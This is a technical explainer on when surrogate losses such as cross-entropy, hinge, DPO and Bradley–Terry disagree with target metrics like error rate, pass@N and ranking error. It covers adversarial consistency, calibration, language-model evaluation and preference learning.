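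### When convex losses still work against an attacker

The counterexample depends on labels assigned by a coin flip, so it doesn't rule out convex losses on all data. Meunier and colleagues show that if some classifier has zero adversarial error, as when the two classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, every loss that passes the ordinary binary test is also adversarially consistent.

In other cases, consistency depends on how the data look after the attack. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, losses like the hinge and logistic are consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Equivalently, after some optimal attack, the points where the two labels are equally likely have total probability zero.

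When the inputs of two classes follow bell curves of equal width and height, centred at −1 and 1, the consistency of convex losses depends on $\epsilon$. The best attack moves each curve towards the other by $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is below 1, the curves still have different centres and the labels are equally likely only at the midpoint, so convex losses are consistent. At $\epsilon=1$, the attacker can make the curves coincide. Both labels are then equally likely at every input, and convex losses are not consistent.

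*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* turns these results into bounds. For an adversarially consistent loss,

$$\text{excess adversarial error}\;\le\;\frac{2.62}{\phi(0)-H(1/2)}\;\times\;\text{excess adversarial surrogate risk}$$

where 2.62 stands for $(3+\sqrt5)/2$. The factor is 5.2 for the ramp in the table and 11.3 for the shifted sigmoid. The constant isn't the best possible in every case, since an earlier result gives a factor of 1 for the ramp.

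Convex losses also have a linear bound if the label probabilities are bounded away from 1/2 after an optimal attack. For example, if one label has a probability of at least 0.75 at every input after the attack, $H(0.75)$ replaces $H(1/2)$ in the formula, and the factor is 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss. Without an attacker, the ψ-transform gives factors of 1 and 3.8. An attack can mix regions with different labels, so the condition can fail even if the original labels satisfy it. Nobody yet has a general way to tell from the original data whether the condition holds after an attack.

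If it fails but the best robust classifier is still essentially unique, the paper gives a weaker bound that depends on the distribution. For the two bell curves, this bound gets worse as $\epsilon$ approaches 1. So with convex losses, the guarantee weakens gradually as the attacker gets stronger and disappears when the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable. The ramp and the shifted sigmoid avoid this but, like other non-convex losses, are harder to minimise.

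The table lists the results by target. "Passes" assumes that the model can be any function.

| Target | A surrogate that passes | A common choice that fails | When the common choice is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, many classes | Cross-entropy, predicting the highest score | Crammer–Singer hinge | One class has probability above 1/2 at every input |
| Error rate, with abstention at cost 1/2 | Crammer–Singer hinge, abstaining without a clear lead | Cross-entropy, always predicting the highest score | One class has probability above 1/2 at every input |
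| Distance between ordered ratings | Absolute error on one score, rounded | Cross-entropy, predicting the highest score | One rating has probability above 1/2 at every input |
| NDCG | Squared error on normalised gains, then sorting | Cross-entropy on each document, then sorting | Yes/no relevance labels, independent given the query |
| Pairwise disagreement | Squared error on the net preference for each pair, then a search for the best order | Any convex loss on one score per document, then sorting | For cross-entropy on each document: preferences come from yes/no relevance labels |
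| MAP | Squared error on about $r^2/2$ quantities for pairs of documents, then a search for the best order | Any convex loss on one score per document, then sorting | For cross-entropy on each document: labels independent given the query |
| Adversarial error rate | Ramp or shifted sigmoid | Hinge, logistic or unshifted sigmoid | Some classifier has zero adversarial error |

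## Measure the disagreement in neural networks and language models

The theory so far mostly describes worst cases, often for models that can be any function. For a trained network, it is usually easier to compute the surrogate and the target on the same held-out examples and see how often they disagree. The most common disagreement arises because training makes the scores larger while changing few of their signs.

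### Growing scores

Suppose a binary classifier gets 95 held-out examples right with a margin of 2 and five wrong with a margin of −2. Its cross-entropy is 0.227. Tripling all the scores changes no labels, so accuracy stays at 95%, but cross-entropy rises to 0.302. The loss on each right answer falls from 0.127 to 0.002, while the loss on each mistake rises from 2.13 to 6.00. If training also fixes one of the five mistakes, the cross-entropy is 0.242. This model is more accurate than the original but ranks below it on cross-entropy.

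Training on cross-entropy pushes scores up in this way because no finite weights minimise the loss once a linear model separates the training data. Doubling the weights then lowers the loss on every training example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights have grown in proportion to $\ln t$. Their direction approaches that of the separating boundary with the largest margin, but the gap shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, while the training loss falls like $1/t$. So the boundary can still be improving when the training loss is almost zero. The loss on any held-out example on the wrong side of the limiting boundary grows like $\ln t$, so one such example is enough to make the held-out loss rise without limit.

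The theorem covers linear models and, under extra conditions, networks that train only one layer. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a full convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images.

| Epoch | Size of last layer's weights | Held-out cross-entropy | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
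| 2,000 | 25.9 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have selected the model from epoch 50, which makes about 40% more mistakes than the final model. If nearly all of the loss at epoch 4,000 came from mistakes, the average loss per mistake was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true label.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that late in training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test cross-entropy got worse. They also found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, as were networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights.

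Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one positive number, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. This can't change any predicted label. In the example above, it gives both the original model and its tripled copy scores of size 2.94, a stated probability of 0.95 and a cross-entropy of 0.199. The model with four mistakes gets 0.168, so cross-entropy now ranks it first.

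### What rescaling fixes

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works by splitting a model's cross-entropy into two parts. Refinement error is the part that would remain after the best possible transformation of the model's predicted probabilities, and calibration error is the part that this transformation would remove.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Refinement error | Calibration error |
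|---|---|---|---|
| 95 right, margins of size 2 | 0.227 | 0.199 | 0.028 |
| 96 right, margins of size 6 | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.075 |

When they tracked both parts for a network on CIFAR-10, the minima came at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimised neither part. They recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch, keeping the epoch with the lowest rescaled loss, and removing the calibration error at the end. They report that this lowers test loss for several kinds of models and data. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) supports a similar method for choosing the strength of regularisation. Selecting on classification error and then rescaling gave the best test error and very good calibration.

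Later work also found that overconfidence is less universal than it seemed in 2017. Berta and colleagues cite several studies in which large models that saw their training data only once were well calibrated without any correction, and others in which fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) damaged that calibration. This fits the explanation above. In a single pass every example is new to the model, so a confident mistake raises the training loss, which keeps the scores from growing unchecked. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that cross-entropy and squared error guarantee calibrated probabilities only at their minimum and with unlimited data.

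Calibration can also get worse while cross-entropy improves. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports an experiment in which cross-entropy fell by 15% between epochs 30 and 80, while the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose by 8%. Presumably the model got better at telling the classes apart, and this lowered cross-entropy by more than the worse calibration raised it.

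Rescaling removes only the reversals that come from the size of the scores. In the earlier comparison of two sources of information, both models already output the true probabilities, so the best temperature is 1. Cross-entropy still ranks source B first, even though source A leads to fewer mistakes.

### Squared loss in place of cross-entropy

The squared loss $(1-m)^2$ doesn't have this problem during training because, as Soudry and colleagues note, it has a finite minimum. A network flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly reaches the minimum when every margin is 1, and raising the scores further increases the loss. In the example with 95 right answers, the squared loss is lowest, at 0.19, when the margins have size 0.9, and it rises to 1.40 at size 2 and 26.2 at size 6.

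This makes it hard to compare a network trained on squared loss with one trained on cross-entropy, since the two losses favour scores of different sizes. Suppose the network trained on squared loss classifies every held-out example correctly with a margin of 1. If we read its scores as log-odds, its cross-entropy is 0.313, so it ranks behind the first model above, which makes five mistakes but has a cross-entropy of 0.227. Comparing the networks by squared loss is just as unreliable, because it penalises the large margins that cross-entropy favours. The only sensible ways to compare them are by the target itself or by their probabilities after both networks have been recalibrated on a separate held-out set. Bounded scores alone are not evidence of a lower error rate.

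### How to measure the disagreement

The following procedure needs only saved copies of the model from different points in training, called checkpoints, and a held-out set.

1. Compute the surrogate and the target for every checkpoint, on the same examples.
2. Count the pairs of checkpoints that the two criteria put in opposite orders. A rank correlation gives much the same information in one number. Spearman's version is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.
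3. Plot the losses of individual examples, or at least record their median and 95th percentile. If a few examples account for most of the average, the ranking depends on them.
4. Fit a temperature for each checkpoint and repeat the count. Reversals that disappear came from the scale of the scores.
5. Choose the checkpoint by the target, then report its performance on data that played no part in the choice.

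The six checkpoints in the CIFAR-10 table form 15 pairs. Cross-entropy and the error rate agree on one pair (epochs 100 and 200), another pair is tied on cross-entropy, and the remaining 13 are reversals. The Spearman correlation between the two criteria is −0.90, so picking the checkpoint with the highest loss would give a lower error rate than picking the one with the lowest. The last pair shouldn't count for much, because its error rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points, and with 10,000 held-out examples, chance alone moves an error rate near 9% by about 0.3 points.

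The result also depends on which checkpoints one includes. Both criteria usually improve quickly early in training, so adding many early checkpoints raises the correlation between them without showing whether they rank late checkpoints the same way. The count should cover only the models one is choosing between.

The fifth step isn't always possible. The target may require human graders or long experiments, and a small model may score no better than chance on it. One then needs an easier measure, and the reversal count on models whose target scores are known is the best available evidence of whether to trust it.

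### Mean and median loss in language models

A language model predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its cross-entropy is the average loss over all tokens. A small share of tokens can dominate this average. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the median loss per token is a better guide than the mean.

In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on 120 made-up facts about fictional places and people. Each fact had 30 question-and-answer versions, 20 for training and ten for testing. Between epochs 4 and 12, the mean test loss rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346, but accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. The examples with the highest losses were mostly fill-in-the-blank sentences, for which the model tended to predict a question mark. It could still give the same facts in answer to other phrasings.

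Over the 12 epochs, the share of wrong answers correlated at 0.84 with the median loss and 0.27 with the mean loss. But the median was worse for picking a checkpoint. The mean loss was lowest at epoch 4, which also had the highest accuracy. The median kept falling, from 0.0009 to 0.0001, so choosing the lowest median would have meant picking epoch 12. A correlation over the whole run mostly reflects the large early improvement, whereas choosing a checkpoint depends on small differences near the end.

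The second experiment used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the predictions of a "teacher". Guo, Dennis and colleagues trained students the same size as the teacher on simple children's stories. They gave some students the teacher's full list of token probabilities and others only the top few. Another language model then rated continuations of 200 story openings on a scale from 1 to 5.

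| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 2.01 |
| Student, all probabilities | 1.489 | 0.632 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 2.06 |

The student that saw only the top five had the worst mean loss and the highest rating. It was rated significantly higher than the student that saw everything, but its lead over the teacher was not statistically significant. This student had a loss above 10 on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher. Those tokens add at least 0.29 to the student's mean loss, which is more than the whole gap between its mean and the teacher's. They had little effect on the ratings, probably because the ratings depend on what a model writes, and a model can write well without using the rare words a human author might have chosen.

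Mean loss ranked models very well when they were trained in the ordinary way. For 18 checkpoints that differed only in size, learning rate and training time, its rank correlation with the ratings was −0.98 (negative because low loss goes with a high rating), about as good as that of any other summary of the losses. The mean and the median ranked 96% of pairs of these checkpoints the same way. For the 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, the mean's correlation with the ratings was only −0.19, compared with −0.91 for the median, and the two agreed on just 51% of pairs.

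The mean loss is a good guide when the candidates differ in how well they learned the same task, but a poor one if some of them learned from a different objective. Comparing the mean with the median is a way to notice such a difference in objective, and it takes almost no extra computation. The median shouldn't replace the mean, since a model could predict almost half of all tokens very badly without raising its median loss. The experiments were small, and the authors recommend reporting the mean, the median and the 95th percentile together.

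### Forecasting benchmark scores from loss

Developers often use the loss of small models to predict how a larger one will score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 130 training runs, for models of up to 17 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. Within this family of models, loss tracked accuracy closely, and an S-shaped curve relating the two explained more than 95% of the variation. Other proxies, such as the probability of the correct answer, did about as well.

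Even so, loss wasn't the best basis for a forecast. One method first predicts the loss from the amount of computation and then the accuracy from the loss. When they fitted it on smaller runs and applied it to larger ones, its predictions were off by 6.4% to 6.7% on average. Predicting accuracy directly from computation, with the formula

$$-\ln(\text{accuracy})=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each benchmark, was off by only 2.0%. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies. This is a different failure from a reversal. If the curve from loss to accuracy always slopes the same way, loss can rank every pair of models correctly and still lead to a bad estimate of how accurate a larger model will be.

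The close relationship also depended on the training data. Models trained only on a general web dataset improved steadily on general questions but stayed near chance on code and mathematics, so a falling loss on web text would not have indicated progress in either.

Loss is a much worse guide to the ranking when the candidate models have little in common. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation between loss on general web text and benchmark accuracy averaged 0.36. Loss on expert solutions to the benchmark problems, weighted by the probability the expert model assigned to each token, did no better, at 0.33.

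Their alternative also runs each model over expert solutions, but it records 80 statistics, including how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model is at each step. A weighted combination of these reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to. The comparison with loss on web text is somewhat unfair, because the combination's weights were fitted to the models' scores on other benchmarks, while the loss was used without any fitting. The best single statistic, chosen in the same way as the weights, reached 0.54.

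The same idea worked for choosing training data. Patel and colleagues wanted to rank 25 text collections by how well a billion-parameter model would score after training on each. They trained tiny models instead and measured how often the expert's token was among the models' top five predictions, giving common tokens more weight. This method ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed for one large model. Ranking by small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more computation to do as well, because the smallest models answer almost at random.

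In a third test, they used one model's first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps on ten easier benchmarks. The typical error was 0.059 when they predicted from loss, 0.055 from computation and 0.024 from their best statistic. Loss still gave the best forecast on three of the ten benchmarks, and its error was only 0.001 on one set of easy science questions. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, its error was 0.094, compared with 0.003 for their best statistic. All three methods had fitted the early HellaSwag scores well, so a good early fit didn't show which forecast to trust.

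### At least one success in N samples

For some tasks a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. A user can then sample many answers from a language model and keep any that pass. The target is pass@N, the probability that at least one of $N$ independent samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, pass@N for that question is $1-(1-p)^N$.

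Suppose two questions each have one right answer. Model X answers the first correctly with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.05, while model Y answers each correctly with probability 0.2.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.55 | 1.61 | X |
| pass@1 | 0.475 | 0.200 | X |
| pass@4 | 0.593 | 0.590 | X |
| pass@5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | Y |
| pass@10 | 0.70 | 0.89 | Y |

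X nearly always gets its first question right on the first try, so extra samples add little there, and its second question needs more than ten. The conflict comes from averaging over questions, as it did with absolute and squared errors. It could not arise with a single question, because pass@N always rises with $p$.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found this conflict in practice. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems, using cross-entropy on the final answers without reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

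| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved the model's first attempt but made repeated attempts less useful. The model put increasing probability on its most likely answer to each problem, which was usually wrong, so further samples mostly repeated the same mistake.

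Their modified loss is $-\ln\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)$, the cross-entropy of succeeding at least once in $N$ tries. Its gradient is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when $p$ is far below $1/N$ and close to 0 when $p$ is far above it. For $N=10$, the factor is 0.79 at $p=0.05$, 0.30 at $p=0.2$ and almost 0 at $p=0.9$, so questions that ten samples would solve anyway have almost no effect on training. This loss is 0.46 for model X and 0.11 for model Y, so it ranks the two models as pass@10 does. In the experiments, the best results for a given number of samples came from training with a similar $N$, and no single $N$ was best for all numbers of samples.

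The effect was weaker when the model learned to write out its reasoning. Between epochs 3 and 5, ordinary training raised pass@1 from 9.0% to 9.9%, while pass@64 fell from 61.7% to 60.9%, a drop within the margin of error. With the modified loss, pass@64 reached 64.3% by epoch 5, but pass@1 was only 7.8%.

Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1. This is true for one question but not for an average over several. If model X's second success rate were 0.04 instead of 0.05, its cross-entropy would be 1.66 and Y would rank first on that measure, although X would still be far ahead on pass@1. Cross-entropy is a compromise between the two targets, since its logarithm adds a large loss for any question on which a model's success rate is very low.

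### Would unlimited data remove the mismatch?

Part of the decline in pass@256 could be ordinary overfitting. On the training problems, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each right answer a probability of 1, which also maximizes pass@N for every $N$. The two criteria conflict only on problems where the model doesn't know the answer.

With unlimited data they would still disagree about those problems. Suppose the model can narrow a problem to two answers but no further, and the first is right in 90% of such cases.

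| Probabilities of sampling the two answers | Cross-entropy | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.82 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

When two answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 of being correct, cross-entropy is lowest for a model that assigns them those probabilities. The best strategy for a single try is to always give the likelier answer, while for ten tries it is to sample the two with nearly even probabilities (about 0.56 and 0.44). More data won't change this unless it lets the model work out the answer. But anyone who knows the true probabilities can apply either strategy when sampling, so the mismatch is in the sampling rule as much as in the loss. For two answers, the best rule for $N$ samples is to use a temperature of $N-1$. A good rule is harder to find for long answers, because changing the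 temperature of each token is not the same as changing that of the whole answer.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that overfitting doesn't fully explain their result. Late in the first epoch, they computed how a training step on problems the model hadn't yet seen, and so couldn't have memorised, would affect test performance with 256 samples. A step on the easiest of these problems would have made it worse.

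The held-out surrogate helps distinguish the two causes. If it gets worse while the training loss falls, as with the CIFAR-10 network, the model is overfitting the surrogate, regardless of how the target changes. If the held-out surrogate is still improving while the target gets worse, more data of the same kind probably won't help.

### Questions with several right answers

A question can have many acceptable answers, such as different programs that pass the same tests, while the training data contain only one. The target criterion is then the probability that a verifier, a program that checks answers, rejects the model's answer. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) constructs a case where minimising cross-entropy on correct demonstrations selects a model that is wrong a quarter of the time.

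Every question has three possible answers, of which the first two are correct. An expert chooses between these two by a fair coin flip, and training can choose from the following models:

- The true model gives the two correct answers a probability of 1/2 each.
- Every other model picks a favourite among the two correct answers to each question. It gives the favourite a probability of 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. There is one such model for every possible list of favourites.

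If no question appears twice in the training data, some list of favourites matches every demonstration. The model with that list has a training loss of $\ln(8/5)$, or 0.47, while the true model has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore selects a model that answers wrongly 25% of the time, even though a perfect one was available.

This failure is overfitting. On new questions, the expert's answer matches the model's most probable answer only half the time, so the selected model's expected cross-entropy is 1.27, against 0.69 for the true model. A held-out set would expose the overfitting. More data from the same set of questions would too, because questions would start to repeat with different answers. The selected model loses its advantage once about 14% of the demonstrations differ from its most probable answers. The proof avoids this by using a larger set of questions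 for each larger sample, so it shows that no fixed sample size is enough for every set of questions.

With unlimited data, a low cross-entropy does guarantee a low rate of wrong answers, provided the expert is always right. If a model gives the wrong answers a total probability of $\delta$, only $1-\delta$ is left for the correct ones, and this alone puts its expected cross-entropy at least $-\ln(1-\delta)$ above the expert's. So

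$$\text{probability of a wrong answer}\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the excess cross-entropy on new questions. An excess of 0.02 limits wrong answers to just under 2%. As with earlier bounds, one needs to know the lowest possible loss to use this, and here that is the unpredictability of the expert's own choices.

A mismatch can remain with unlimited data if no available model can imitate the expert. Suppose that for the same expert the only choices are the following:

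- Model V gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so it is never wrong.
- Model W gives them 3/8 each and the wrong answer 1/4.

The expected cross-entropy is 2.31 for V and 0.98 for W, so cross-entropy ranks W first however much data there is. V's only fault is that it rarely gives one of two equally good answers, which doesn't affect the verifier's score. According to Dhanakshirur and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues proved that cross-entropy can fail in this way when the available models can't match the expert.

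### A penalty on spread-out predictions

As a remedy, Dhanakshirur and colleagues propose adding the entropy of the model's predictions, multiplied by a constant λ, to the cross-entropy. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more answers. In their example it is 0.69 for the true model and 0.90 for the others, so the true model ranks first on the training data if λ is above about 1.08. They prove that a related penalty works more generally, as long as λ grows with the sample size, the models have only finitely many patterns of which answers get nonzero probability, and no nonzero probability is too small.

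They then fine-tuned language models on one worked solution per problem, with and without the penalty, and measured how often a single answer passed the verifier.

| Task | Model size | Cross-entropy alone | Best result with penalty | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 8 |
| MBPP, short Python programs | 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 1 |
| MATH, competition problems | 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 4 |

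Taking the best of several settings exaggerates the gains a little, but every value of λ tested beat plain cross-entropy on all three tasks. The best value varied by task. Accuracy on GSM8K was still rising at the largest λ, while most of the gain on MBPP had disappeared at λ = 6. The gains also largely vanished when the training data contained only final answers without reasoning, which supports the idea that the penalty helps when there are several ways to reach a right answer.

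The explanation is probably incomplete. In the theory, the penalty helps by removing probability from wrong answers that the model would otherwise sometimes sample. But in the reported tests on MBPP and MATH, the model always chose the most likely next token, so small probabilities on other tokens had no direct effect. The penalty must also have changed which token was most likely.

This correction makes the model more confident, whereas Chen and colleagues improved pass@N by making it less confident. In the example with two possible answers, a strong enough entropy penalty would move the model's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 towards 1 and 0. At 1 and 0, pass@1 would rise from 0.82 to 0.90 and pass@10 would fall from 0.965 to 0.90. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single answers, so their results don't show whether the penalty still helps when a model gets many tries.

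## Judge a loss for learning from preferences

For many requests, such as advice or a summary, no program can check a language model's answer, so developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Training uses these comparisons to learn a score for each answer. The target criterion is the share of comparisons in which the score puts the two answers in the wrong order.

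### The Bradley–Terry loss and DPO

Let $y^+$ be the answer that a rater preferred for the prompt $x$, and $y^-$ the other one. A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. Its usual training loss is the logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores as the margin:

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

This is the cross-entropy of the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))})$. If $r(x,y)$ exceeds $r(x,y')$ by 1, 73% of raters prefer $y$.

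The language model then usually goes through reinforcement learning, which raises the reward of its answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, retrace the derivation:

1. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually its own starting point.
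2. If $\pi$ can be any distribution over answers, the best one is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.
3. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
4. That term cancels in the difference between two answers, so the formula can replace the reward in the logistic loss.

The result is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}$$

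The loss depends only on the ratio of the two changes. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely has a loss of 0.59. A model that makes the preferred answer half as likely and the rejected one a sixteenth as likely has the same loss.

Both losses look safe by the earlier tests, but those tests assume a model that can choose the score difference for each pair of answers separately. If we treat each pair as an input and the score difference as the score, the logistic loss is classification-calibrated, and an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ limits the excess ranking error to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. A model that scores single answers can't choose every difference separately, because the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. With ten answers, it can choose only nine of the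 45 differences independently.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of preferring one answer to another multiply across comparisons. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the odds for A over C must be 9 to 1, or 90% of raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions that leads to this model. Each answer has a fixed true value that is the same for all raters, and raters disagree only because each adds a random personal bias. The difference between the biases on two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every pair.

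Reward-modelling data are also sparse. Each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so the network has to estimate its score from similar answers. By contrast, a public arena that ranks chatbots with the same statistical model had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 systems.

### The right order without the right scale

Someone who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward needs only the order of the rewards, not the size of the gaps between them. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) therefore proposes order consistency as the aim. Whenever one answer has a higher true reward than another, its learned reward should be higher too, even if the two answers respond to different prompts.

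Nobody observes the true reward, so a model can only learn to agree with noisy labels. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely with the labels orders most pairs correctly, but the bound is very loose. If 5% of labels are wrong, no model can expect to agree with more than 95% of them, and the theorem guarantees the correct order for at most 11% of pairs.

The formula for excess error from the beginning gives a more useful bound. If each label is right with probability at least 0.75, a misranked pair adds at least 0.5 to the expected disagreement with the labels, so the share of misranked pairs is at most twice the excess disagreement. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong and a model disagrees with 12% of them, the excess is 2 percentage points and the model misranks at most 4% of pairs.

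Order consistency allows losses other than Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, one answer labelled "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier on them. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

They compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, with six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model served as the rater and supplied the true rewards, and they added noise so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. To test a learned reward, they generated 500 answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest learned reward and looked up its true reward. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the noise increased. Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

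The noise in these experiments followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the results can't be due to a wrong assumption about the raters. The classifiers were presumably easier to fit to 40,000 or fewer noisy comparisons. The experiments don't show how well either method works with human raters, whose disagreements may not be noise.

Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the learned rewards, especially when the answers to one prompt were all of similar quality. Larger gaps in quality produce cleaner labels. But a simulated rater can easily compare a poem with tax advice, which people may find harder.

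A learned reward can also put answers in the right order and still misrank models that give varied answers. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A model that always gives the middle answer averages 2, and a model that alternates between the worst and the best averages 1.5. Learned rewards of 0, 2 and 6 keep the answers in the same order but rank the second model first, with an average of 3 against 2.

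### Answers that a model can barely tell apart

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that the usual preference losses have no useful H-consistency bound for certain hypothesis classes. They assume three things about the class:

- For every pair of answers, some model in the class ranks it correctly.
- The class includes the model that gives every answer a score of 0.
- However small a number $\epsilon$ one picks, there is a pair of different answers that no model in the class scores more than $\epsilon$ apart.

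Suppose the data consist of a single pair of the last kind, with $\epsilon=0.01$, and all raters prefer the same answer. No model can then have a logistic loss below 0.6882. A model that scores everything 0 has a loss of 0.6931, only 0.005 higher, yet it fails to rank the pair while another model ranks it correctly. (The paper counts the tie as an error, but a model that scores the rejected answer slightly higher has almost the same loss.) As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the excess loss approaches zero while the excess error stays at 100%. So any bound that holds for every distribution must allow an error of 100% even when the surrogate regret is zero.

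Two paraphrases may get nearly the same scores, and misranking them does little harm. But two answers that differ only in the dose of a medicine could also get nearly the same scores, and misranking those could be harmful.

The third assumption requires a single limit on the score difference to hold for all models at once. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy it because they are continuous functions, but the continuity of each model doesn't guarantee a shared limit. If a class allows scores to grow freely, a model that ranks the pair correctly by 0.001 can have its scores multiplied by 1,000, and the limit fails. The theorem therefore applies to models whose scores are capped, for instance by a limit on the weights. It also needs infinitely many possible answers, because with a finite number some smallest gap remains, though it may be tiny.

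The paper proves an exception that relies on such scaling, like the one for realizable distributions in ordinary classification. If there are finitely many pairs, their labels are certain, and some model in the class ranks them all correctly, then driving the DPO loss to zero also removes all ranking errors.

### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong first show that a useful bound exists if every model in the class keeps the scores of any two answers at least $\gamma$ apart. Continuous models can't do this. If their preference between two answers changes as the prompt changes, the score difference has to pass through zero somewhere. So they move the requirement into the loss and replace $\phi(m)$ by $\phi(m-\gamma)$. A misranked pair now costs at least $\phi(-\gamma)$, which gives

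$$\text{ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{shifted surrogate risk}}{\phi(-\gamma)}$$

The full theorem splits the right-hand side into a part for the surrogate regret and a part for the class's inability to reach the margin.

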